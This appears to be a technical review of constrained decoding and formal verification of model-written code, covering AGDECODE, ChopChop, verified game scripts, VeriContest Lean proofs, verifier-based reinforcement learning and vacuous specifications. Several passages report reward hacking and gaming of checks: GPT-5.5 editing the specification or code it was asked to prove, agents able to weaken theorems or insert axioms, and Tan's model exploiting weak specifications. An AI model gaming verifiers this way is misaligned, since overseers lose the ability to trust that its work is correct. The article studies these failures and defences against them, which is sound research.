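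The paper illustrates holes with a much smaller language. The prefix `str foo =` declares a piece of text called `foo` and leaves a hole for an expression. The grammar allows a quoted string, a whole number, a decimal, a name or a sum. Only the quoted string works, because numbers have the wrong type, sums never produce text in this language, and the program has not declared any names. A checker with a perfect solver would allow a quotation mark and block the digit `5`. After `"bar"`, it would block a plus sign.

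For C, the software translates the grammar's rules into constrained Horn clauses, which are implications that a solver can combine. The clause for division, slightly simplified, is:

left side has value a, and right side has value b, and b ≠ 0 ⟹ the quotient has value a ÷ b

Similar clauses carry the variables' values from one statement to the next. The solver then tries to fill the holes so that none of the three errors can occur for any input to the function. Clauses can refer to themselves, so a finite set of them can describe expressions of any length.

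In one test, CodeLlama-13B wrote `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null, and later began to read from the array with `arr[`. The checker allowed the bracket, but blocked it when the researchers deleted the assertion. AGDECODE cannot guarantee memory safety in general because it has no full model of memory. For example, reading past the end of an array is not one of the three errors it checks for.

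Maghera and colleagues warn that mistakes are easy to make when writing such rules by hand. Path conditions are also hard to follow by eye. Another of the paper's examples sets `a` to 0 and then returns if `a < 1`. The paper lists three errors in the statements that follow, but the function always returns before reaching them.

### When the solver answers "unknown"

The researchers prove that AGDECODE is sound and complete if the solver always answers, and they checked the core of the proof by computer. Real solvers sometimes give no answer, which leaves two options:

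- In conservative mode, the checker blocks the token. This keeps it sound but makes it incomplete.
- In speculative mode, the checker allows the token and continues. A later query covers the whole prefix, so it may still confirm or reject what the checker let through.

The experiments used speculative mode with a limit of five seconds per query. CodeLlama-13B wrote C functions for 77 tasks at three temperatures, which produced 11,804 queries.

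| Solver's answer | Share of queries | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| No safe completion | 43% | 0.001–0.002 seconds |
| Safe completion exists | 34% | 1.1–2.0 seconds |
| No answer in time | 23% | stopped at 5 seconds |

The timeouts alone add about two seconds for each token the checker allowed. In separate tests on older hardware, Nagy and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B took 0.08 seconds to produce a token.

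Most timeouts came from unfinished expressions, and longer programs did not necessarily take longer to check. After `arr[i`, the index might be `i`, a sum such as `i + 1`, or a longer name that begins with "i", and the solver has to consider all of these. Once the statement is complete, only one reading remains and the check is often quick. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement and going back if the check fails.

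The prototype cannot backtrack, so generation can reach a dead end. For example, once the model has written `*` to read through a pointer, it must continue with a pointer that is known to be safe, and there may not be one. A perfect solver would have blocked the asterisk in that case, but speculative mode can let it through. By contrast, if the checker blocks `[` after `arr`, the model can still turn the expression into a safe test such as `arr == NULL`.

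The checker allowed about 29 tokens per run, which is short for these tasks, so many runs probably ended early. The researchers use individual programs to show that the method can work, but they do not show how much it helps, because they do not count how many finished programs were safe or did what the task required.

Other systems show how much backtracking matters. In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026) checked every token against the rules of a small language for questions about images, but did not backtrack. Depending on the model, 73% to 80% of the programs obeyed all the rules, compared with 49% to 61% when a mask enforced only the grammar. They suspect that the remaining failures were dead ends. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) describes a system that saves its state after each complete unit of syntax and returns to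 it if the next unit cannot lead to a valid result. If it runs out of retries, it enforces only the syntax from then on, so the output can still finish but may break the other rules.

### Pruning the possible programs

In ChopChop, the user writes a small function, called a pruner, that removes unacceptable programs from the set of possible completions. Nagy and colleagues introduce it with the toy task of writing a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written `1+2` so far.

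1. ChopChop lists the ways to read the text. Either the 2 is complete, or it is the start of a longer number.
2. For each reading, it builds a description of every program that could follow. The set is infinite, but the description is finite because it can refer to itself, as a grammar does.
3. One pruner removes every program that contains an even number. This eliminates the reading in which the 2 is complete, and leaves numbers such as 21 and 223 in the other.
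4. Another pruner removes every program with an odd total.
5. ChopChop checks whether anything is left. The sum `1+21` is, so the prefix is viable.

If the model's next token is `+`, the number ends at 2 and no valid completion remains, so ChopChop blocks the token. It would allow another `2`, because `1+22` can become `1+221`.

The first serious application was refactoring, in which the model rewrites an expression without changing its value. Given `start + (end - start) * scale`, CodeLlama-7B multiplied `start` and `end` by `scale` and subtracted one product from the other, but left out the added `start`. ChopChop would have blocked the end token at that point. It treats two programs as equivalent if a fixed list of algebraic rules can turn one into the other. It can therefore reject a correct answer, but this seems to be rare. Among 600 outputs generated without the pruner, the researchers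 found only eight arguably equivalent programs that the rules could not prove equivalent.

The other application was type checking for part of TypeScript. The table combines results for three models at five temperatures.

| Task | No mask | Grammar only | Grammar and pruner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring: equivalent program | 17% | 26% | 83% |
| TypeScript: program compiles | 72% | 60% | 86% |

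The grammar lowered the compilation rate for TypeScript because it covered only part of the language and blocked valid code outside that part. With Mündler and colleagues' dedicated type checker, which supports more of TypeScript, the rate on the same tasks was 96%. These figures don't measure whether the code passed any tests.

ChopChop's type pruner errs in the opposite direction from that checker. It never removes a well-typed program in its part of TypeScript, but it lets through some ill-typed ones, which a final check rejects. The pruner also cannot undo a choice that later turns out to be a mistake. In one program generated without the pruner, CodeLlama-7B declared `divisors` as a constant and then tried to reduce it inside a loop. The pruner would have blocked the reduction, but the model could not have gone back to remove `const`. In such cases, models often filled the rest of the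 program with blank space or comments.

For CodeLlama-13B on TypeScript, the overhead was 107 to 173 milliseconds per token on top of the 81 that the model needed, so generation took two to three times as long. Nagy and colleagues nevertheless call the overhead very small.

ChopChop's main restriction is that whatever a pruner leaves must have a finite description. The set of numbers that end in an odd digit has one. The possible values of a loop counter are much harder to handle, because each value would need its own entry. Maghera and colleagues say they did not test ChopChop on C for this reason. Their own approach has the solver handle the arithmetic, but the solver sometimes times out.

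### Game scripts that cannot crash

Li and colleagues at Netflix avoided the problem by restricting the language. In their game *Dungeon Crawl Infinite*, players describe a new ability, such as a poison attack, and a model writes the script for it while they play. A script that crashed or ran forever would ruin the game.

The scripts are written in sLua, a simplified version of Lua in which every variable has a declared type. Where a script needs a number, the checker builds a small grammar that contains only numbers and the names that can lead to one. If several constructs are possible, it runs a parser for each and drops those that the next piece of text rules out. The checker doesn't need a general solver because there is so little to work out in sLua.

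Li and colleagues prove that every script the decoder completes will finish and run without errors in the game. The proof relies on several restrictions:

- Functions can call only functions defined earlier, so calls cannot go round in a circle.
- A `while` loop stops after 100 rounds, and a `for` loop fixes its number of rounds before it starts.
- Effects can trigger other effects, but only to a depth of three.
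- Scripts cannot create lists or other structures that grow, so they cannot read past the end of one.
- Scripts never handle a missing object. To damage whoever is standing on a square, for example, a script passes a function to `WithActorAt`, and the game runs it only if someone is there.

The proof also assumes that the game's own functions work for any input of the right type.

Under these restrictions, a `while` loop that needs 150 iterations stops at 100 without an error, possibly with the wrong result. The theorem also doesn't limit running time. Three nested `while` loops can run for a million iterations, which might temporarily freeze the game.

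The theorem also does not guarantee that the model will finish writing the script. In one case, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder tried to start a comment with `//`, although sLua has no comments. The checker allowed the first slash as a division sign and blocked the second. The model then produced many lines of valid but pointless arithmetic. The researchers stopped any script that passed 1,500 tokens, and their method failed only on scripts that exceeded this limit.

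To measure quality, the researchers asked each model to write a set of four abilities from each of eight descriptions, ten times per description, and let the models correct failed code. Qwen with the checker completed more sets than Claude 3.5 Sonnet without it, but 38 of Claude's 80 sets scored at least 90 out of 100, compared with 33 of Qwen's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored the sets and may have favoured its own. The checker slowed Qwen from 18.9 to 7.6 tokens per second.

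## Rust programs that must be proved correct

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its results are right. But it may still be possible to prove a particular program correct, and software can check the proof. A language model can therefore search for the proof without being trusted, because the software rejects a wrong one.

### Reversing an integer

One problem from the programming site LeetCode asks for a function that reverses the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321 and −45 becomes −54. The number is a signed 32-bit integer, which can be at most 2,147,483,647. If the reversed number is too large to store, the function must return 0. Here is a simplified solution in Rust:

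```rust
fn reverse(x: i32) -> i32 {
    if x == i32::MIN { return 0; }
    let mut rest = x.abs();
    let mut result = 0;
    while rest != 0 {
        // return 0 here if the next line would overflow
        result = result * 10 + rest % 10;
        rest = rest / 10;
    }
    if x < 0 { -result } else { result }
}
```

Each round of the loop moves the last digit of `rest` to the end of `result`. The first line handles the smallest possible integer, whose positive counterpart exceeds the type's maximum by one.

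A postcondition is a statement that must be true whenever the function returns. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, require the output to equal a value that they define separately, using whole numbers of unlimited size. The definition relies on a function f of the remaining digits c and the result so far r:

- f(0, r) = r
- f(c, r) = 0 if 10r + (last digit of c) is greater than 2,147,483,647
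- f(c, r) = f(c without its last digit, 10r + (last digit of c)) otherwise

The correct output is f(x, 0) for a positive x and −f(−x, 0) for a negative one.

To prove the postcondition, someone has to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and remains true after every round. For this loop, the invariant is that neither variable is negative and that f(`rest`, `result`) equals the answer for the original number without its sign. With x = 123:

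| Rounds completed | `rest` | `result` | f(`rest`, `result`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 0 | 321 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 321 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 | 321 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 | 321 |

The proof then has four steps:

1. Before the loop, `rest` is the original number without its sign and `result` is 0, so the invariant is true.
2. If the invariant is true before a round, it is true afterwards, because the round changes the two variables exactly as the third line of the definition does.
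3. If the next digit would make the result too large, the program returns 0. The second line of the definition gives 0 as well.
4. When the loop ends, `rest` is 0. By the first line of the definition, `result` is the correct answer, and the program only has to restore the sign.

The loop always ends because `rest` loses a digit each time.

A computer could instead test this function on all 4.3 billion inputs. But another problem in the same collection takes a sorted list of up to 100,000 numbers, and there are too many such lists for any computer to test.

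### What has to be trusted

Two kinds of software can check an argument that a program is correct. Verus, a verifier for Rust, turns the postconditions and invariants that the programmer writes in the source code into logical conditions and passes them to a solver. In Lean, the proof is a mathematical object, and a program called the kernel checks every step. Anyone can check a Lean proof again from the file alone, but nobody can re-check the solver's result outside Verus.

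Lean does not read Rust, so Serbanuta and colleagues first translate the program with two tools, Charon and Aeneas. A loop becomes a recursive function, and each arithmetic operation returns either a number or a failure, so the proof has to deal with overflow. The theorem is then about the Lean version. It holds for the running program only if all of the following work correctly:

- Lean's kernel, along with the three standard axioms that it accepts without proof.
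- Charon and Aeneas.
- Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that stops two pieces of code from changing the same data at once. Aeneas relies on its guarantees, as Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) explain in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*.
- The rest of the Rust compiler, since the proof concerns the source code and the computer runs the compiled version.

The specification must also say what was wanted, which no proof can establish.

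The translation deserves the most suspicion. Klaus and colleagues cite an analysis that found that Hax, another translator from Rust to Lean, changed the meaning of some code. Serbanuta and colleagues ran their translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the output matched that of the Rust programs every time. That is reassuring, but the cases came from only 105 of 1,007 problems.

They also had to restate each of the benchmark's specifications, which were written for Verus. Of the restated versions, 658 accepted every correct test case and rejected every incorrect one. Agents reviewed most of the others, but they checked only a sample of 40 from two groups totalling 178, leaving 138 specifications neither tested nor individually reviewed.

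### GPT-5.5's first attempts

The integer problem comes from a benchmark introduced in *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026). It has 946 problems, 690 from LeetCode and 256 from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Each problem has an English description, a Verus specification, a Rust solution that the contest site accepted, a proof and a set of tests. The median solution is 32 lines long and the median proof is 83 lines, while the longest proof is 1,226 lines.

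GPT-5.5, with one attempt per problem, scored highest of the ten models tested at writing code from a description, proving given code, and completing the whole chain.

| Task | What the model received | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code | description | 92.18% |
| Write the code | specification only | 67.65% |
| Prove given code | specification and code | 13.95% |
| Whole chain | description | 5.29% |

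In the whole chain, the model also had to write the specification, which it got right 48.31% of the time when tested on that task alone. Multiplying the three separate scores gives 6.2%, so the chain's low score is about what those scores would predict.

Verus is a rare language, and many of the failures resemble those in TLA+. Syntax errors were the most common reason for a failed proof in every model. When models wrote code from a specification, they often copied the types `int` and `nat` into the code, although Verus allows these only in specifications and proofs. In 36.0% of its failed proofs on a later version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 had changed the specification or the code it was supposed to prove.

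Xie and colleagues had produced most of the reference proofs with an agent running the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which could check its work with Verus and revise it. The score of 13.95% therefore does not mean that the proofs were beyond the models of the time. If the agent had no proof after 20 minutes, an expert gave it advice or finished the proof by hand. The researchers dropped any problem still unproved 20 minutes later, which removed 354 of the 1,360 problems they attempted for the later version. As a result, the benchmark contains only problems that an agent and an expert could prove fairly quickly.

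### Draft, check and revise

In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the given code correct in Lean for all 1,007 problems, including 61 that the original evaluation had left out. Splitting some specifications into parts gave 1,325 theorems, which three agents working in parallel proved in about 35 hours. The median time per proof was 3.4 minutes and the median cost was $1.20, for a total of $1,792.

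Each theorem went through the same process:

1. A fixed series of automatic proof methods tries the theorem and leaves whatever it cannot prove.
2. The agent drafts the rest of the proof.
3. It runs Lean on its own copy as often as it likes, reads the error messages and revises the draft.
4. It submits the proof for an official check. If the check fails, the agent receives the errors and revises again, for up to 40 checks or three hours.
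5. The researchers check the accepted proof again from scratch in a clean copy of the project.

The official check accepted 71% of the proofs at the first submission, and no proof needed more than seven submissions. The agent had usually made many revisions in step 3 before submitting, so the 71% is not a first-attempt success rate. For the integer problem, Opus 5.5 needed three official checks and about two minutes to write some 150 lines of Lean. It found nearly the same invariant as the benchmark's Verus proof, which it had not been shown.

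Without further rules, an agent could cheat by weakening the theorem, for example to the claim that `reverse` returns some number, or by adding the theorem as an axiom, which Lean would accept without proof. The official check therefore requires the theorem and all the translated code to match the original byte for byte, and it rejects any proof that depends on an axiom beyond the standard three. The second rule also excludes `sorry`, which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. An agent that judges a theorem to be false may give up on it and state its reasons.

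### Why the success rate rose

The model, the number of checks and the proof language all changed between May and October. To separate their effects, Serbanuta and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

| Model | Language | Checks allowed | Problems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Verus | 1 | all 946 | 13.95% |
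| Opus 5.5 | Verus | 1 | 50 with the longest proofs | 36% |
| Opus 5.5 | Verus | 10 | the same 50 | 98% |
| Opus 5.5 | Lean | 40, plus free runs of Lean | 47 of the same 50 | 100% |

Switching to Lean explains little of the rise, since Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems in Verus. A year earlier, models had done worse in Lean than in Verus. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), models wrote both code and proof from a specification, and succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The sets of tasks differed somewhat between the languages.

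Repeated checking made the largest difference in the table, raising Opus 5.5's result from 36% to 98%. It helps older models too. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson et al., 2026) describes a similar loop for Dafny with up to 20 rounds. On DafnyBench, where the task is to restore the invariants and other proof hints removed from 782 programs, GPT-5.5 verified 54.6% in one attempt and 88.9% in the loop. *SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) shows that how a system uses the error messages also matters. Its system sorts Dafny's errors by type and, if an invariant is missing, asks the model for only that invariant. It verified 91.6% of 178 programs, about 14 percentage points more than a loop that just passed the errors back.

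But a weak model gains little from feedback. Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, proved 4.86% of the VeriContest problems in one attempt and only 11.84% after twenty rounds of repair.

Newer models also did better. Opus 5.5 solved 36% of its problems at the first attempt, well above GPT-5.5's 13.95%, even though the 50 problems it was given had the longest proofs. However, the reference proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have seen some of them in training.

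Memorisation is much less likely to explain the results in Lean, because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems. Serbanuta and colleagues gave nine models the same ten theorems at five levels of reasoning effort, with up to ten official checks each. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved nothing in 43 attempts, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 48 of 50. Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten theorems at every level. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, proved none at low effort and eight at the highest. *SeVerus* (2026) found a similar gap in Verus, where GPT-6 Sol did substantially better than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

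The jump therefore seems to need both a capable model and repeated checking. Nobody reported running GPT-5.5 in the full loop on VeriContest, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Proofs are also becoming cheaper. In a second run over the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146. Opus 5.5 proved the other 179. The recorded cost was $643, about a third of the first run's, although the usage records were incomplete.

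Contest problems are short and self-contained, and Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well the results carry over to their customers' code. When Klaus and colleagues applied two AI provers to real cryptographic code in early 2026, the provers handled routine steps well, but people still had to find the loop invariants. Opus 5.5 found the invariants for the contest problems itself, so people may no longer need to do that step.

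### Verified programs that are too slow

Results on DafnyBench have risen steadily and now leave little room for improvement. The paper that introduced the benchmark reported 68% in 2024. A year later, Bursuc and colleagues reported 96%, but they counted a program as verified if any of several models succeeded, and the best single model reached 89.2%. Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in June 2026. In October, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 on part of the benchmark.

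Breen and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 250 contest problems. For each problem, the model receives a description and a specification and must write the code and the proof. GPT-5.5 produced verified solutions to 11.6% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 56.4% for AxDafny's loop. The researchers then converted the verified programs for the easy and medium problems to Python and ran the contest's original tests on them.

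| Difficulty | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |
| Hard | 50 | 14 | – | – | – |

Only 38 of 127 verified programs passed. None of the failures was a wrong answer, as the proofs should ensure. But the specifications set no limit on time or memory, and a slow, simple method is often easier to prove correct than a fast one. Converting the Dafny programs to Python also caused some of the delay, because Dafny's sets and maps run slowly in Python. The VeriContest proofs avoid this problem because the contest sites had already accepted the programs as fast enough.

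### Training against a verifier

A verifier can also improve the model itself, by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues tried this on a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters. The model made eight attempts at each task, with up to 20 turns per attempt to write Dafny code, run the verifier and revise. Training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that task.

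The simplest reward is 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else. If all eight attempts at a hard task fail, they all score 0, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them. Ma and colleagues instead give partial credit for the share of the required conditions that the verifier could prove, such as postconditions and array bounds. An attempt with 80% of them proved scores higher than one that doesn't compile. They fix the list of conditions in advance, so the model cannot earn credit by inventing an easy invariant such as `true`.

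This share gives a score between 0 and 1, and a complete, honest proof earns a bonus of 2. Changing the specification subtracts 1 point and forfeits the bonus. Telling the verifier to assume something without proof subtracts 3. An honest partial proof therefore never scores below a complete proof that uses either shortcut.

The researchers tested each version of the model on Dafny programs kept out of training. In the first task, the model had to write the code and proof together. In the second, it received correct code and had to write only the proof hints.

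| Training | Code and proof | Proof hints only |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the original model | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| fine-tuning on reference solutions | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| reward with partial credit | 93.5% | 76.7% |

When the model had to write both code and proof, a second model, trained only to write proof hints, helped it during reinforcement learning and testing. Without that help, the 93.5% result falls to 88.7%. The researchers also chose the version of each model that scored best on the test programs, which probably slightly inflates all the trained models' results.

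The fine-tuning result shows most clearly what a verifier adds to pre-training. Fine-tuning, like pre-training, imitates existing text, and it made the model worse even though the text consisted of correct solutions. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a finished proof shows what success looks like, but not what to try when an attempt fails. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including its mistakes and the verifier's responses to them.

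Some of the skill carried over to Verus, which this training did not include. On a set of short Rust problems, the share of programs the model could write and prove rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. The verifier still has to check every program the trained model writes.

Training against a verifier can also teach a model to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that this happened in an earlier experiment with Dafny and partly explained why the average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

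## Proofs that succeed against an inadequate specification

Experts had reviewed the VeriContest specifications before any model tried to prove a program against them. A model that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by requiring too little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate this with a function that should return the largest number in a list. A wrong version in Dafny might look like this:

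```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the method. It has no postcondition, so the verifier only has to show that it finishes and cannot fail while running. Dafny still accepts the method with the postcondition `ensures result >= 0`, because the return value 0 satisfies it. With or without that postcondition, the method returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

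The table shows which results different postconditions would allow for that list.

| Postcondition: the result is... | 7 (correct) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything (no postcondition) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| at least 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| at least as large as every number in the list | allowed | – | – | allowed |
| in the list | allowed | – | allowed | – |
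| in the list and at least as large as every number in it | allowed | – | – | – |

Only the last row describes the largest number. The requirement "at least 0" is also too strict for some lists. The largest of −3 and −1 is −1, which is less than 0, so Dafny would reject a correct program and accept the one that always returns 0.

A specification can also be inadequate because its precondition, which states what the inputs must satisfy, excludes valid inputs. The proof doesn't cover those inputs. *VERINA* (2025) describes a task that asks for the k most frequent numbers in a list, where k is at most the number of different values. A model wrote "less than" instead of "at most", so a program could return nonsense for the list 5, 3, 7 when k is 3 and still pass. If no input can satisfy the precondition, every program passes.

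### Three tests for a verified program

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single figure for "verified" programs combines three properties, which they test separately:

1. Acceptance: the verifier accepts the program.
2. Reference: the proof refers to the stated specification. In Dafny, at least one postcondition must name a function that a separate specification file defines.
3. Requirement: the specification matches what the user asked for.

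The method without a postcondition passes the acceptance test but fails the reference test. If the specification file defines a function `MaxCorrect` that is true for any non-negative result, and a postcondition refers to it, the method passes both tests but still returns 0.

The reference test takes less than 10 milliseconds because it only reads the code, but it is crude. A useful postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x` fails if the programmer wrote it directly in the method, so a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. The test also passes a named function that is always true.

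To see how far the properties diverge, the researchers rebuilt a pipeline published by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in 2025. In their version, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a Dafny program, the verifier checks it, and Dafny converts it to Python. The last two columns give shares of the programs that the verifier accepted.

| Benchmark | Accepted | Had any postcondition | Referred to a defined specification |
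|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The original designers were not trying to write postconditions, so the low figures are not a defect in their pipeline. Their example prompt gives the expected results as `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model followed that pattern.

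But it is easy to conclude too much from the 99.1% alone. Dafny accepted 1,625 HumanEval programs, but only 1,270 programs passed HumanEval+, which has more tests for the same problems. So at least 355 accepted programs, or 22%, gave a wrong answer or failed in some other way. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems are harder, the figure is about 40%.

The researchers' own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that fails the reference test. They gave it ten attempts at each problem in two Rust benchmarks, then ran hidden tests on the programs whose components all had proofs.

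| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but Vempaty and colleagues did not sort them by cause. Some could also have come from errors in the conversion from Dafny to Rust, errors in the test software, or slow code like that in Breen and colleagues' tests.

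### Specifications written by models

VeriContest directly measures how well models write specifications. In the original May 2026 version, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct one 48.31% of the time. Xie and colleagues have since revised the benchmark and extended it to 1,006 problems, on which GPT-5.5 scores 57.16%. The model is the same, so the rise is not evidence of progress. GPT-5.5 writes correct code for 97.51% of these 1,006 problems.

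A specification counts as correct if its precondition is equivalent to the reference and its postcondition gives the right verdict on every test case. The published error shares give this breakdown:

| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| syntax error | 31.0% | 35.3% |
| wrong precondition only | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| wrong postcondition only | 2.7% | 20.2% |
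| both wrong | 0.9% | 6.8% |

Most of GPT-5.5's failures were Verus syntax errors. The compiler reports these, so a second attempt could fix many of them. Among the specifications without syntax errors, 83% of GPT-5.5's and 42% of Opus 4.7's were correct. The errors in the rest are more dangerous because no compiler can report them.

One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search, but the only postcondition it proved was that the result has two entries. Verus accepted the proof, and the code passed every test. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same problem, but Verus rejected its proof. A benchmark that counted only accepted proofs would have credited Opus 4.7 and failed GPT-5.5. Training that rewards only accepted proofs has the same flaw, and Tan found that a model learned to exploit weak specifications.

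### Plans and temporal logic

The gap also appears when models translate a user's request into input for planning software. In PDDL, the standard language for such problems, one file describes the possible actions and another gives the starting state and the goal. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If a user wants block A on block B and the model writes the goal the other way round, the planner will find a valid plan for putting B on A.

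*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024) found that 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem files were valid PDDL and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the requested task. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports these two figures as the range for how often such translations have the right meaning. The models tested are now more than two years old, so the range is a poor guide to current ones.

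Zuo and colleagues could not simply compare the text of two files, because many different files describe the same task. Their method works as follows:

1. It turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every stated fact.
2. It adds facts that the goal implies. With only three blocks, a goal of A on B and B on C implies that C is on the table and nothing is on A.
3. It looks for a way to pair the objects in one graph with those in the other so that the graphs match exactly.

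The researchers proved that this gives the right answer, but step 2 needs separate code for each kind of planning problem, and they wrote that code for three kinds.

Later studies have not produced directly comparable results. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) retested models on 13,203 of the same tasks, but scored outputs by their character overlap with the reference. A goal with A and B swapped would score nearly as well as the correct one.

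*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure. The system accepts a file only if it parses, fits the given actions and yields a valid plan, and a second call to the model finds no conflict with the request. If a check fails, the model can try to repair the file up to twice. Even so, accepted files often differed from the reference. The main tests used GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, especially on problems with durations and quantities. Some differences may be harmless, because outside the three supported kinds of problem, the comparison requires both files to contain the same facts, apart from the names of objects.

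Temporal logic, which engineers use to state how a system must behave over time, offers another way to get a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Take the requirement that every request eventually receives an answer:

- always (request → eventually answer)
- (always request) → eventually answer

The upper formula is correct. The lower one requires an answer only if there is a request at every moment, so a system that never answers satisfies it if at least one moment has no request.

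In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models handled the syntax of this logic substantially better than its meaning. On 56 security requirements, their main error was applying words like "always" to the wrong part of the sentence, as in the lower formula. The models did substantially better when they built the formula in Python, much as going through Python helped with UCLID5 in Mora and colleagues' work.

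### Testing specifications on right and wrong answers

A specification should allow every correct output and forbid every incorrect one. To test this on examples, Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, a tool that converts a Verus postcondition into an ordinary program. They ran the converted postconditions on a median of about 270 correct and 2,600 wrong outputs per problem. Some wrong outputs came from faulty versions of the solution, which were written by a model or made by small automatic edits. Others were made by changing correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1.

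Post2Exe found 60 postconditions that allowed a wrong output, even though at least two experts had reviewed each problem. In the problem about positions in a sorted list, the benchmark's specification had allowed the answer −9 and −8, because it restricted only results that were −1 or at least 0. In all, 132 of the 1,006 specifications (13.1%) needed correction at some stage. One of them, about making burgers from a given stock of tomato and cheese slices, allowed an empty answer even when a solution existed, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

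Vempaty and colleagues applied the same checks to VCG's output. Of 1,316 VeriContest programs that had complete proofs and passed the hidden tests, only 535 also had a specification that passed. The 781 failures overstate the number of weak specifications, because the precondition must match the reference exactly. A proof that doesn't need the reference's limit on input size fails the check, even though it is stronger than required.

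The method can miss errors in a specification if nobody supplies a wrong output that the specification accepts. For the list 5, 3, 7, a postcondition that requires only that the result be at least as large as every number would reject the wrong outputs 0 and 5, so neither would expose the error. The wrong output 8 would expose it because the postcondition accepts 8.

Some postconditions also cannot run as programs, for example because they make a claim about infinitely many values. Post2Exe could not convert 15% of the benchmark's postconditions. Among the LeetCode problems, the share rose from 5.3% for easy ones to 18.0% for hard ones. Serbanuta and colleagues had similar trouble testing their restated specifications, which run as Rust programs. For 134 specifications, the check could not go through all the values, and for another 169, the tests did not finish.

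Generating the correct outputs requires a correct program. Benchmarks include one, but a user asking for new software usually doesn't have one. Users can write a few examples by hand, and VCG runs its programs on the examples in the problem description, but a few examples are a much weaker check than thousands.

### Comparing a specification with a reference

Proving that two specifications are equivalent removes the dependence on examples. For preconditions, Xie and colleagues require a proof that the model's version allows every input that the reference allows, and no others. GPT-5.5 writes the proofs, Verus checks them, and experts compare the two preconditions by hand if no proof succeeds. The researchers considered models too unreliable to prove equivalence for postconditions. That judgment may already be out of date, because Opus 5.5 has since proved many harder theorems in Lean.

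The two specifications must also use the same vocabulary. Danso and colleagues point out that comparing temporal formulas is meaningless if one refers to `request` and the other splits requests into several events. They gave the models a fixed list of names, but many used other names. A mask could enforce the list.

The greater limitation is that the comparison requires a correct specification to exist already, so it is useful for measuring models but almost useless to someone who needs a new one. Rosa and colleagues therefore keep the reference specification out of their repair loop and have a model review the file instead. In their main tests, the same model wrote and reviewed the files, so it could misread a request the same way both times.

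### Asking the user to confirm a formal statement

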